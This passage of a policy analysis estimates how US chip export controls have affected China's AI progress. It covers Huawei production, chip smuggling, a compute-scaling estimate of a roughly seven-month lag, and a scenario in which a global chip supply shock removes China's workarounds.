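China's experience shows how an AI industry fares with less compute than its rivals, but not how it would fare if its compute stopped growing, because China's compute has kept growing. Huawei's output nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026, and chip smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025.

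A smaller but growing supply of chips should produce a steady lag. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that each doubling of the time horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute. If Chinese labs had equally good methods and a seventh of the American compute, their models would be about 1.3 doublings behind. That is nine months at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, and about four months at the 2026 pace. The measured lag of seven months is between the two. The match may be partly luck, because a country's total compute is a poor guide to how much its best lab uses on one model. But it suggests that the controls delayed Chinese AI by about half a year without stopping it. Some of that delay would have happened anyway, since Chinese companies had less money to spend.

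The controls may not have had their full effect yet. Huawei is using up its foreign memory in 2026, and the rule on rented chips is only weeks old. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper that argues for keeping the controls, predicts that China's shortage will get worse as demand grows. If China's lag grows well beyond a year by 2028, the controls will look much more powerful than they do now.

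A global chip supply shock would remove most of the ways China coped with export controls. Its smuggled and rented chips, and Huawei's stockpiled dies and memory, all came from factories in Taiwan and South Korea that were still supplying the rest of the world. If those factories stopped, China would have little to smuggle or rent.

China's own production gives a rough minimum for the computing power it could add each year. About 990,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips probably use Chinese memory, and each has about half the computing power of an H100, for a total of roughly 500,000 H100e a year. That would still increase China's 2025 stock by about a quarter, provided that SMIC could keep its foreign-made machines running.

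Chinese labs have also been able to learn from labs ahead of them. They could see which methods worked, download strong models and train on the outputs of better ones. If American labs stopped getting new chips too, they would have no one ahead to learn from and would have to find the next improvements by experimenting on a fixed number of chips. However, they would start with far more chips than any Chinese lab has had.
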